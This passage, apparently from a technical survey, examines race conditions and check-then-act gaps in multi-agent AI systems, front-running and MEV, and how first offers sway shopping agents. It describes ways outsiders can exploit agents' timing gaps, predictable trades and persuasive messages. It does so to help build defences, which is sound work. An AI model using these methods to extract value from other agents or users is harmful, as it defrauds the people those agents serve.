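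One successful rerun proves little, because a model's results vary from run to run. In the personal assistant tests, 45.5% of failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded on a rerun with no changes. If a failed task has that chance of succeeding each time, two successes in a row would occur 21% of the time and five in a row about 2%. The reviewer should therefore also rerun the overlapping version and compare the success rates.

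Serial runs can also make timing look more important than it is, because later agents see finished work and may have more facts. In the clinic, for example, an agent that started last could find notes from every earlier call. A useful second test is to add a guard like the one on checkout, which lets agents overlap but makes each one reread the data it relies on just before it acts.

### Changing how many agents share an item

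Timing faults should become more common as more agents change the same item, and disappear when nobody else touches it. Let j be the failure rate when an agent has the item to itself, and h the share of stale reads that spoil an otherwise good result. If the two causes are independent, the expected failure rate is:

`F = j + (1 − j) × h × P`

P is the chance of a stale read, as in the previous section. Suppose j is 20%, h is 50%, each agent changes the item once every ten minutes, and an agent reasons for one minute before acting.

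| Agents sharing the item | Chance of a stale read (P) | Expected failure rate (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 24% |
| 4 | 26% | 30% |
| 8 | 50% | 40% |

If the measured rate stays near 20% throughout, poor judgement is the more likely cause. If it climbs as in the table, the rise above 20% is an estimate of how much timing adds.

The total number of agents should stay the same, because larger teams also have more messages to read and more work to divide. Geng and Neubig found that scores on the Python libraries rose when the team grew from two engineers to four and fell at eight. They blame both conflicts between related pieces of code and the manager's limited ability to keep track, and their test can't separate the two. The API key teams performed worse as they grew, but fewer of their agents did anything, which is hard to explain by agents overwriting each other.

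Khan used a better design for this purpose, with one set of runs in which 2 to 16 agents wrote to a single item and another in which eight agents were spread over 2 to 32 items. The software rejected between 9% and 93% of attempts as outdated, depending on the run. In a separate test on six workflows modelled on published examples, stale reads appeared in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 sessions without one.

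### Forcing a particular order

Test software can hold back the agents' tool calls and release them in a chosen order. For the shared budget, it would let both agents read $1,000 before either pays. In a control run, A would read and pay before B reads. If the overspend occurs only in the first run, timing caused it. If it occurs in both, B's judgement is at fault. If B rechecks the balance before paying and stops, the gap still exists, but B's caution prevented the overspend that time. Because the software creates the bad order on purpose, the test doesn't measure how often that order arises naturally.

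The stale-file test by Liu, Fang and Qian used this method. Its control runs, in which the file did not change, show that the outdated text caused most of the errors.

Khan examined sixteen common agent arrangements and found six in which one agent can read an item while another writes to it. When agents ran at the same time, stale reads occurred in all 20 runs of each of these six arrangements and never in the other ten. The results were identical for GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.2, so in this test the arrangement, rather than the model, determined whether stale reads occurred.

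### Checking every order in a small model

A forced run tries one order at a time, while a model checker tries them all. Khan described a simplified multi-agent system in TLA+, a language for specifying a system's possible states and the steps between them. A program called TLC then followed every possible sequence of steps, up to a size limit, and looked for four faults:

| Fault | What happens | Smallest example |
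|---|---|---|
| Stale-generation | another agent changes a value while the first is still working from the old one | two agents, one item |
| Phantom-tool | someone removes a tool after an agent has planned to use it | two agents, two tools |
| Causal-cascade | a result stands although the system has cancelled the work it relied on | two operations |
| Tool-effect reordering | actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent requested | one agent, two items |

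For stale-generation, agent A must read the item before B writes to it, A must finish after B's write, and B's value must differ from the one A read:

`A reads < B writes < A writes`

TLC found an example of each fault. The simplified agents can write any value, so the examples don't depend on bad reasoning. TLC also showed that accurate reads are not enough to prevent stale-generation, because a value can change after an agent reads it but before the agent finishes.

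A fault found in a small system can also occur in larger ones, since the extra agents could do nothing. Finding one shows that the design allows the fault, but not how often it happens. Finding no fault is weaker evidence, because it covers only the sizes the checker finished. Khan's largest complete check covered 9.3 million states with two agents, one item and three operations. With three agents and six operations, the checker explored more than 150 million states in ten minutes without finishing.

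The TLA+ work shows that these faults can happen. To prove that software prevents them, Khan used Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust. Khan proved that two working versions of a shared store always prevent stale-generation, and that a third does so only if every agent that reads also writes. The proofs for the other three faults cover formal models and small programs.

Khan also tested the causal-cascade protection with live models. A planner wrote a plan, an executor acted on it, and a supervisor could then cancel the plan. Supervisors cancelled 120 plans in 600 sessions. The executor's result wrongly remained after every cancellation without the protection and after none with it.

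### The same faults in deployed frameworks

Khan found tool-effect reordering in LangGraph, one of the frameworks from the first section. LangGraph's standard component for running tools starts all the calls from one model response at once. Khan gave models a five-step job that had to happen in order, from creating a database to sending live traffic to it. Each model requested the steps in the right order, but the fastest tool took effect first, so live traffic could reach a database that did not yet exist. When Khan made all the tools equally fast, the steps always took effect in the right order.

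The fault appeared only when a model requested several steps at once. GPT-4o-mini did this in all 30 of its runs, and the steps took effect in the wrong order in 22 of them. Llama 3.2 did it in 3 of 30 runs, and the order was wrong in 2. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and never triggered the fault. The agent's record always listed the results in the order requested, so a reviewer who read only that record would see nothing wrong. When Khan ran the calls one by one, the steps took effect in the right order in all 33 responses that had requested several at once. The tools and their delays were simulated, so these rates don't describe live systems.

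Khan found lost updates in Letta, another of those frameworks. When four agents added their next step to the same block of shared memory at the same time, 18 of 24 additions disappeared over six rounds. Letta refreshes shared state before the model generates, but this does not stop agents from overwriting each other afterwards. For LangGraph, Khan found 34 outside projects on GitHub with reports that mention its error for simultaneous writes. Developers therefore do run into the problem, but the count excludes silent overwrites, which produce no error.

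### Where random output limits the proofs

Khan assumes deterministic generation, where an agent given the same inputs always produces the same output. Some systems come close to this by recording each model response and replaying it after a crash. But most agents can give different answers to the same prompt. The proofs about recorded runs still hold, because they don't restrict what an agent writes. The assumption matters when a reviewer concludes that an agent would have decided differently if given the current value.

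Khan tested that conclusion by replaying decisions with the current value in place of the stale one. In a task that sorted support tickets into three priority levels, the decision changed in 150 of 200 replays. In a workload with an editor and a reviewer, the software flagged 143 stale reads, but only the reviewer's 43 stale reads changed a decision. Because output is random, a run with no stale reads doesn't show that the next run will also have none.

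Random variation can also change a decision when the value stays the same. A reviewer who uses this test should replay the stale value as well, and count only the additional changes that the current value produces. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a safe number of replays for estimating each rate to within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ:

`n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)`

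Estimating a rate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 185 replays. Khan's 200 replays of the ticket task are enough. The estimate for an agent that resolved tickets is less precise because it comes from only 33 replays, 18 of which changed the agent's decision.

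## Finding checks that expire before the agent acts

Suppose an agent can pay any invoice under $500 without asking a manager. It opens invoice 31, sees that the $400 total qualifies, and spends a minute working out which department to charge. During that minute, the supplier edits the invoice to $900. The agent then tells the payment tool to pay invoice 31, and $900 leaves the account without a manager seeing it.

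That minute is a check-then-act gap, the interval between checking a condition and acting on it. Security engineers call the problem time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. The agent's $400 is a stale read, and the agent used it to decide whether a payment needed permission. Anyone who can change the invoice during the gap can therefore get the payment that the rule was meant to stop. In a summary of the month's spending, the same stale read would only have made the summary wrong.

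The damage also depends on what the agent sends to the tool. An order to pay exactly $400 would have given the supplier nothing extra. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in computer files. A program checks that a file with a certain name is safe, then opens whatever file has that name a moment later. The usual solutions are to keep hold of the file itself instead of its name, or to check and open it in one operation. Specifying the exact amount doesn't help if the company blocks the supplier during the minute, because the payment is no longer allowed even though $400 is still the right amount.

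### Online shops that checked too early

Many of the vulnerabilities that Warszawski and Bailis found in e-commerce software were of this kind. Of the 22, nine could corrupt stock counts, eight let customers spend a gift voucher more than once, and five let them get goods without paying for them. In the last group, a customer could add a laptop to the basket during checkout and pay only for the pen that was there when the shop calculated the total.

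Only one of the 12 applications, Spree, had none of these faults. It checked a voucher's limit before and after marking the voucher as used, and again near the end of checkout. Simultaneous requests could still interfere with each other, but the result was a failed checkout rather than a free purchase. Three other applications avoided the basket fault by reading the basket once and using that reading for both the total and the list of goods.

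A lock can fail to cover the check, as happened in Magento. The software locked the stock record before changing it, but had already read the stock level for its check outside the transaction. A Magento user described a similar problem in a live shop, where the stock count had reached −14.

In their 2017 study, Warszawski and Bailis tested their own copies of the software, and in eight cases slowed the connection to the database to make the fault easier to trigger. Their counts therefore show what attackers could do but don't measure how often attacks happened. *RACEDB*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Kwon and Lee, reports that automated tools still often fail to detect such faults in web applications.

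### Amazon's October 2025 outage

An expired check can do great damage even when nobody exploits it. Late on October 19, 2025, programs lost access to DynamoDB, a database service that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the failure to a race condition in the software that maintains the service's DNS records, which tell other computers where to connect. One program produces plans for these records, and three independent workers apply them. The failure happened in this order:

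1. One worker checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied and started work, but unusual delays slowed it down.
2. The planning program produced many newer plans, and a second worker quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second worker started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. The delayed worker applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main regional record, overwriting the newer plan.
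5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which emptied the record and left the workers unable to apply any further updates.

Engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the DNS records after a little over two and a half hours, but services that depend on DynamoDB continued to have problems until the following afternoon.

The workers used transactions, so no record mixed two plans. But they checked that a plan was the newest only once, at the start, rather than in the transaction that changed each record. A condition in that transaction to block any plan older than the one in place would have stopped step 4. The clean-up was also flawed, because it judged plans by their age and deleted one that was in use. AWS switched off the automation worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before turning it back on.

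The AWS outage involved ordinary programs, so it is only an analogy for AI agents. The fault there occurred only after an unusually long delay, but an agent that reasons between its check and its action creates a delay every time.

### Sixty-six office tasks

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for these gaps in the work of language-model agents. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. They removed tasks designed to test malicious instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left the 66 tasks of TOCTOU-Bench. They then read the correct sequence of tool calls for each task and labelled the task vulnerable if a later call assumed that something read by an earlier call had not changed. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable.

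The label means that a gap exists, not that anyone exploited it. Many everyday tasks have one, because an agent usually has to read a message or calendar before acting on it. Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the main model:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | a model rewords the user's request to discourage risky sequences | vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
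| State monitoring | software stops the agent when its calls match a pair of tools that GPT-4o labelled risky | detected 25% of vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the vulnerable ones the agent planned |
| Fused tools | one tool performs both the check and the action | average gap in the Slack tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories (the tool calls that an agent actually made) containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If each task produced one trajectory, the number of vulnerable trajectories fell from about eight to about five, which could easily be chance. The paper doesn't explain why about 80% of plans counted as vulnerable but only 12% of executed trajectories did, so the 12% doesn't reliably show how common these gaps are.

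The improvement, even if real, suggests that better instructions can't remove most gaps. An agent asked to book a free slot has to look at the calendar first, however the request is worded. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the limited improvement to the tasks' specific wording, which left the agent little choice of tools, and expect rewriting to help more with open-ended requests. The monitor was weak because it judged pairs of tools by their descriptions, without seeing the request. This also limited the fused tools, because they covered only the pairs identified by the monitor's labels.

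Fusing tools shortened the gap by about 95%, and the earlier formula for stale reads implies that the chance of an accidental change falls by about the same proportion. But the model no longer gets the result of the check before the action happens, so the fused tool has to contain the rule for whether to act. A tool that reads a price and then buys is safe only if it also enforces a maximum price. A short gap also remains unless the system holding the data performs the check and the action as a single operation.

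### Ten browser agents

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and finds only two that focus on check-then-act gaps in agents. One is *Mind the Gap*, and the other is the study by Jiang and colleagues, which tested ten open-source agents that operate web pages. An agent looks at the page, decides what to do and then clicks, while the page keeps changing.

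The researchers built nine test pages that changed on a fixed schedule after the agent looked at them but before it clicked. They added five real websites, although Rashidi's survey describes these as "many".

| What changed | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Page layout | a subscription pop-up covers the link the agent chose | 7 of 10 |
| A value | a ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the agent's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
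| Time limit | a one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that handled layout changes selected a button by its identity in the page's code. Most of the others clicked on a position on the screen, where something else might have appeared. Identifying the right button did not help when the price beside it had changed. The price cases are the clearest check-then-act gaps, because the user set a limit and the seller could profit from charging more. An expired password mostly wastes time, since the site rejects it, though an agent may keep retrying.

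Jiang and colleagues then added a guard to one agent, a sample application from OpenAI. The guard recorded changes to the page while the agent was planning. If it found any just before the click, it cancelled the click and alerted the user. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if even one run went wrong. The agent failed all 14 cases without the guard and none with it. Using a warning in the agent's instructions to be careful about page updates, instead of the guard, made no measurable difference.

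The guard added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and cut the gap from around 10 seconds to about 0.13. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker could not easily time a change to fall within the remaining gap, because planning time varies. They acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can trigger the guard. Their measure counts only wrong actions, not how many tasks the guarded agent finished, so an agent that cancelled everything would get a perfect score.

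Both studies provide direct evidence that agents act on expired checks, but neither tested agents exploiting one another. In the browser study, a scheduled change to the page took the place of another agent.

### Listing the checks

A reviewer can start from the map of shared items and mark every reading that allows or forbids an action. Some checks are in the software, such as a spending limit in a payment tool. Others exist only in the instructions, such as "buy if the ticket costs $600 or less". These deserve particular attention, since the model may be the only thing applying the rule. Tests that grade an agent's work are checks too, and can also happen too early. For each check, the reviewer notes what could change before the action and who would gain:

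| Check | What could change before the action | Who could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The budget covers the purchase | another agent spends the money | the department that buys second |
| The invoice is under $500 | the supplier edits it | the supplier |
| The supplier is not blocked | the company blocks it | the supplier |
| A manager approved the payment | someone changes the amount or payee | the new payee |
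| The agent has permission to buy | the manager withdraws it | the department receiving the goods |

The most urgent checks to fix are those where the person who gains can also make or predict the change, and where nobody can reverse the action. For each one, the system must either repeat the check inside the action or bind the action to the version of the item that the agent checked and refuse if that version has changed.

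### Repeating the check or comparing versions

In the shared budget, agents A and B both read a balance of $1,000, which the system has stored as version 7. To repeat the check inside the action, the payment tool subtracts the price only if the balance at that moment covers it. To bind the payment to a version, the tool subtracts the price only if the balance is still at version 7. A's purchase of $700 goes through either way, leaving $300 at version 8. The two repairs can treat B differently:

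| B's purchase | Repeated check: does the balance cover it? | Version check: is it still version 7? |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | refused | refused |
| $200 | accepted | refused |

The version check rejects a $200 purchase that the budget can afford, so B has to read the balance again and retry. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, with a data snapshot that an agent is trying to put into use. An audit update and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version, but only the failed validation makes it unfit for use. A version check rejects the snapshot in both cases, whereas repeating the check on the facts that matter rejects it only after the failed validation.

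On the other hand, a repeated check covers only the conditions that its author thought of. Suppose A has just bought a $200 printer and B is about to buy another for the same office. The balance covers both, so the repeated check lets B continue. The version check stops B, which can then look at the ledger and notice the first printer. Version checks are safer when the rules are hard to write down, and repeated checks are better when an item changes often for harmless reasons.

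Either repair works only if nothing can happen between the check and the write. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) points out that a comparison made before the write can miss a change that lands in between, so the comparison and the write must form one indivisible step. The version number must also come from the read that the agent based its decision on, which was not the case in Khan's S-Bus test with the frozen copy.

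A version check also misses changes outside the item it covers. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) found that in 296 of 542 commits (saved sets of code changes), the approved file stayed the same while files it relied on changed. Write skew causes the same problem in the example with two accounts. Another agent can empty the equipment account while the travel account stays at the version the paying agent read, so the payment has to be bound to the versions of both accounts.

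When an agent pays an outside seller, the company's ledger and the seller's system can't change in one step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends reserving part of a shared limit before the purchase so that other agents can't use it. B's tool would reserve $700 in the ledger and contact the seller only if the reservation succeeded. If the seller's reply gets lost, the money should stay reserved until someone finds out whether the purchase went through.

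### Approvals that no longer match the action

A manager's approval is also a check, and it may come hours before the action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems in live use relied on some form of approval while the agent was running. They also examined the software that runs such agents, and in eight products they could measure how closely approvals were tied to actions. In four of those eight, the action can change between approval and execution.

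European rules for remote payments address this by linking the payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same principle to agents. A separate system stores the exact tool call, shows the approver a description generated from it, and executes only the stored call. It blocked every scripted attempt to swap the action or reuse the approval, while approvals without this link allowed them all. For the $400 invoice, the manager's approval would cover a payment of $400 to a named account, and the supplier's later edit would not affect it.

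An action can become wrong after it is approved, even if the action itself hasn't changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an application approves marking an invoice as paid, and the company then blocks the vendor. The request still matches the approval, but the reason for allowing it no longer holds. Their software, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the task and to a single use. It marks the approval as used before the action takes effect, so a second agent or an automatic retry can't use it again. If the system crashes after that point, the approval remains used and the agent needs a new one. This prevents some double payments, but it means asking the approver again even when the first attempt did nothing.

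The state that Zhang and colleagues tie to an approval has to include the facts the approval was based on. If that state omits the list of blocked vendors, an old approval still works after the vendor is blocked. The reviewer should therefore ask approvers what would change their minds and add those items to the list of checks.

### Permissions that someone has withdrawn

An agent often proves its permission with a credential, such as a digital token. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a valid credential doesn't prove that an action is still allowed, because another agent may have already spent the full amount allowed or a manager may have withdrawn the permission. The review recommends recording which version of the permission authorised each action and checking whether anyone has revoked it.

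An agent can also keep a permission it no longer needs if no one withdraws it. Rashidi describes this as one form of a wider fault in which software checks authority once and trusts it from then on. For example, an agent receives access to a customer's records for one part of a job and keeps it after that part is finished. PORTICO, one of the systems in Rashidi's survey, issues permissions with a time limit and cancels them when the subtask ends. An expiry time limits how long a forgotten permission can do harm, but if a manager withdraws a permission early, the tool still needs to check for the withdrawal when it acts.

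Revocation and outdated information need separate tests. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* reports that software which checks only for revoked permissions passes every cancellation test but fails every test in which someone changes the item after the agent received permission. A reviewer can delay the agent's action in two runs, withdrawing the permission in the first and changing only the item in the second. The system should refuse the action both times. In a third run, nothing changes and the action should go through, since software that refuses everything would pass the first two.

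## Estimating what acting first is worth

If the payment tool checks the balance at the moment it pays, agents A and B can no longer overspend their shared $1,000. The tool refuses whichever $700 purchase arrives second. Only one department gets its supplies, so each has a reason to be first. The value of being first determines how hard anyone will try for it and how much an operator should spend on controlling the order.

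The most detailed evidence comes from blockchains and stock exchanges, where the competitors are ordinary programs. Evidence about AI agents is newer and comes mostly from simulations.

### How a pending transaction becomes visible

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold copies of. On Ethereum, a user who wants to trade sends a transaction to the network. The computers pass the transaction on to each other, and it waits in a public pool with other pending transactions. Every few seconds, one participant, called a miner until 2022 and a validator since, picks transactions from the pool, puts them in order and publishes them as a block. The ledger processes the transactions one at a time in the published order.

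For a few seconds before the order of transactions is fixed, anyone watching can see what a user is about to do. *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (2021) points out that a transaction's result depends only on the state of the ledger, so an observer can calculate it in advance. An observer who sees that a large purchase will raise a price can buy first, which is front-running. The block's builder can choose the order directly, and others can pay the builder a higher fee for an early place.

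All of this can happen even though the ledger is perfectly serializable.

### What *Flash Boys 2.0* observed

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) studied trading bots on exchanges that run on Ethereum. The blockchain keeps only the transactions that end up in a block, so the researchers used six monitoring computers to record pending bids for nine months.

In one case from November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at about ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. Two bots detected the offer and competed to fill it first. They resubmitted their transactions 42 and 43 times in about 13 seconds, raising the fee each time. The contest was effectively over after five seconds, when the winning bid was more than five times the opening fee rate. The winner took in about $267 and paid about $5 in fees. The loser's transaction also entered the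 block but failed, and it still cost about $1.50.

Daian and colleagues counted more than $6 million in revenue from such opportunities. This is a lower bound because they included only trades that could not lose money and covered only a limited set of exchanges. The typical winner kept 65% of the revenue after fees, and most opportunities attracted only one bot.

A few opportunities were far larger. One block contained a trade worth 101.6 ether, Ethereum's currency, when the standard reward for producing a block was 3 ether. The researchers warned that profits this large from choosing the order of transactions could pay for an attack in which miners rewrite the ledger's past blocks to take the profit themselves.

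### The maximum over every selection and order

Daian and colleagues called this value "miner extractable value". Researchers later replaced "miner" with "maximal", because other parties can also control the order. Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", give this definition:

`MEV(s₀, A) = max over σ in Σ(A) of profit(s₀, σ)`

Here s₀ is the starting state and A is the set of pending actions. Σ(A) contains every ordering of every subset of A. MEV is the highest profit the party in control can make from any of these orderings.

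The number of possible selections and orders grows quickly, from 16 for three pending actions to 9,864,101 for ten. A must also include any actions that the controlling party adds for its own benefit. *Unity is Strength* (2021) measures the profit as the change in that party's balance, and extends the idea to systems that are not blockchains.

The shared budget can therefore serve as an example. Suppose B's department would otherwise spend $700 of its own money on the supplies. With two pending purchases there are five possibilities:

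| What the tool processes | Gain to B's department |
|---|---|
| neither purchase | $0 |
| A's only | $0 |
| B's only | $700 |
| A's, then B's | $0 |
| B's, then A's | $700 |

Acting first is worth at most $700 to B's department, but the department would sometimes come first by luck. *The Specter (and Spectra) of Miner Extractable Value* (2023) uses a random order as the baseline and counts only the gain above it. If both purchases go to the tool in random order, B's department gains $350 on average, so controlling the order is worth another $350.

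MEV is also an upper bound on profit. Mancino and Sevim distinguish it from realized value, the profit that someone captures after competition, delays, failed attempts and costs.

### One purchase before or after another

The loss to an ordinary user is easiest to see in an automated exchange that holds a pool of two currencies. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 X and 1,000 Y, charges no fee, and always keeps the product of the two amounts at 1,000,000. A user pays in 100 Y. The pool now holds 1,100 Y, so it must keep 1,000,000 ÷ 1,100 = 909.09 X, and the user receives the other 90.91 X.

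If someone else buys with 100 Y just before, the user finds a pool of 1,100 Y and 909.09 X. The same payment raises it to 1,200 Y, which leaves 833.33 X, and the user receives only 75.76. That is 16.7% less for the same money. The loss depends on the size of the earlier purchase:

| Earlier purchase by someone else | User receives for 100 Y | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.91 X | |
| 10 Y | 89.20 X | 1.9% |
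| 50 Y | 82.82 X | 8.9% |
| 100 Y | 75.76 X | 16.7% |
| 200 Y | 64.10 X | 29.5% |

When each buyer pays 100 Y, the pool gives out 166.67 X in total whichever goes first. Going first instead of second gains a buyer 15.15 X, and the other buyer loses the same amount. Compared with a random order, a guaranteed first place is worth half as much, about 7.58 X.

The user's quote of 90.91 X was correct when read, but became a stale read once the other purchase went through. If the user set the order to cancel below 90 X, the exchange checks the amount again as part of executing the order, as in the previous section. The user then avoids the bad price but doesn't get the X.

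### Races to hit old prices on the stock market

Conventional markets have similar contests. A dealer posts an offer to sell a share at a fixed price. If news makes the share more valuable, the offer stays at the old price until the dealer's cancellation reaches the exchange. The dealer races to withdraw the offer before faster traders can accept it.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured these races using message records from the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary trading data shows only the winner, but message records also include attempts to trade or cancel that arrived too late, which show that a race took place.

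The researchers found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of London's largest listed companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and a typical one was worth only about half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can move. But races made up about 20% of trading volume, and the researchers estimated the stakes at around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The researchers also estimated that removing the races through a market design such as batch auctions would make trading 17% cheaper for investors.

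An agent that reasons for a minute cannot win a race this short. *EVAGE* (2026) proposes a system of agents that devise and adapt MEV strategies, and lists slow reasoning as one of its main obstacles. In such markets, a slow agent is more likely to lose to a fast conventional program than to another agent.

### Current figures and the dispute over losses

Mancino and Sevim collect more recent measurements:

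| What researchers measured | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Profiting from price differences between conventional and blockchain-based crypto exchanges, 19 large traders | August 2023 to March 2025 | $233.8 million |
| Profiting from price differences between nine blockchains | September 2023 to August 2024 | $8.65 million after costs |
| MEV on Ethereum before validators replaced miners | up to September 2022 | about $675 million |

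These amounts cover different activities and don't add up to a meaningful total. They also don't measure harm to users. Trading on price differences brings prices back into line, which can help other traders, while buying just ahead of a user makes that user's purchase more expensive.

An estimate also has to include what competitors pay for their place, because the winner's profit alone can understate what first place is worth. *SoK* (2023), an earlier survey of MEV across several systems, argues that traders who profit purely from ordering keep almost nothing after paying for their position, because they can all calculate the same prize and bid nearly all of it away. Winners kept far more, 65%, in *Flash Boys 2.0*, when bots bid in public and often had no rival. Mancino and Sevim report that after private bidding became common in 2021, miners earned more and traders less.

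Losses are harder to count. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on a forum run by the MEV software organisation Flashbots, examined a public dashboard that tracks "sandwich attacks", in which a bot trades just before and just after a user. The dashboard showed $4.749 million in bot profits over 30 days in early 2026. Three attacks made up about 99% of that total, but the post calculates that the real profit from those three was close to zero.

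In one of the three cases, a user swapped $1.44 for an obscure token, and the dashboard reported a loss of $1.79 million. It had misread the token's 90% trading charge and valued tokens the bot no longer held. Correcting all three cases cuts the average profit per attack from about $76 to under $1 and the average effect on a user's trade from about $98 to $22.

Flashbots has an interest in this market, but the post's calculation is easy to follow and its main point is sound, since nobody can lose $1.79 million on a $1.44 purchase. The post doesn't show that losses are small overall, because it rechecks only three cases, and $22 per trade is still a real cost. Other methods miss attacks, and Mancino and Sevim treat several published totals as lower bounds.

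### The Peraire-Bueno prosecution

US courts have had difficulty deciding when profiting from transaction order is a crime. In May 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with fraud and money laundering offences, alleging that they took about $25 million in cryptocurrency in roughly 12 seconds in April 2023. The alleged victims were themselves running bots that placed trades before and after other people's pending transactions.

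Prosecutors described a deliberate deception, while the defence argued that the brothers had outplayed other traders in a market where everyone used aggressive strategies. The jury could not agree, so the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025, and prosecutors asked for a second trial. The first trial did not settle where competition ends and fraud begins, so an operator can't assume that the law will deter someone from exploiting the order of actions.

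### Agents that accept the first offer

The best-known evidence on acting first for language-model agents comes from *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. A shopping agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. It had to find the cheapest business that met all of the customer's requirements. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

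Bansal and colleagues tested the effects of search result order and the order in which offers arrived. When they changed only the position of three identical businesses in the search results, the strongest models chose each position about equally often. Arrival order mattered much more. Agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality.

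That range doesn't cover every model. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage. At the other extreme, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some cases took the first offer every time.

The ratio also doesn't show how much money first place is worth. Suppose a contractor makes $50 on each job. Moving from third to first with GPT-4.1 raises the chance of winning by 46.7 percentage points, which is worth about $23 per customer. If an agent always takes the first offer, the same move is worth the full $50.

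Acceptance rates alone also don't show that customers lost out, because taking the first of several equally good offers saves time without leaving the customer worse off. Stronger evidence of harm is that customers often did worse when their agents had more choice. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers, but they did not test that explanation separately.

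The market was also static, so businesses could not learn to reply faster and shopping agents could not learn to wait. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested a related tendency by giving 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels, each presented in both orders. The choices used profiles of 179 real hotels in New York. Five models picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever its price or quality. All five were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves to varying degrees.

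This result agrees with the finding that stronger models can compare options in a list. It doesn't replicate the effect of response speed, because both hotels were in the prompt from the start, whereas a shopping agent in *Magentic Marketplace* had to decide whether to wait for more offers. An operator can test for the effect of speed by delaying one supplier's reply without changing its offer, then repeating the test with a better offer from that supplier.

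### Agents as targets

An agent that trades on a blockchain exposes its pending transactions, as any other user does. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that agents acting repeatedly at machine speed will steadily lose value if their designers treat MEV as a rare event. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) adds that agents may be easier to predict than people because they follow consistent rules about when and how much to trade.

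The real data in Ye and colleagues' paper are prices from 23,000 trades. The average price gap was 0.044% between Ethereum and Arbitrum, a faster network built on top of it, and 0.013% between Arbitrum and Base, a similar network. These gaps show how much a trader might gain, but not how much any agent lost.

The evidence on predictability comes from a simulation of a simple rule-based program that traded at regular intervals. A simulated attacker used the program's last 20 trades to predict the time and route of the next one. The attacker was right every time when the program behaved regularly, 54.2% of the time with moderate randomness, and 16.0% with heavy randomness. The paper's claim that moderate randomness cuts exposure by more than half comes from this simulation. The program was not a language model, whose output would already vary, so the attacker's perfect score probably overstates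 the risk.

The sums at stake may also be small for now. Ye and colleagues report that agents had made over 140 million blockchain payments by early 2026, worth $43 million in total. The average payment was about 31 cents, which leaves little to extract from a typical payment, though a few may have been much larger.

Language-model agents have a further weakness, because someone can change what they decide as well as when their actions take effect. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the systems through which agents hire and pay each other, propose "generative extractable value" (GEV) to cover both:

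`GEV = best gain with control of order, messages and context − best gain when acting honestly`

Other agents read messages from the controlling party and retrieve context as background information. The gain from controlling the order alone corresponds to ordinary MEV. Gains are expected values before subtracting the cost of obtaining control.

Sun and colleagues describe a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three agents would bid $100, $90 and $80, so the winner pays $90. If the seller sends a persuasive message that adds no relevant facts but makes each agent bid $5 more, the same agent wins but pays $95. The seller gains $5 without changing the order of the bids, and the auction software has worked correctly.

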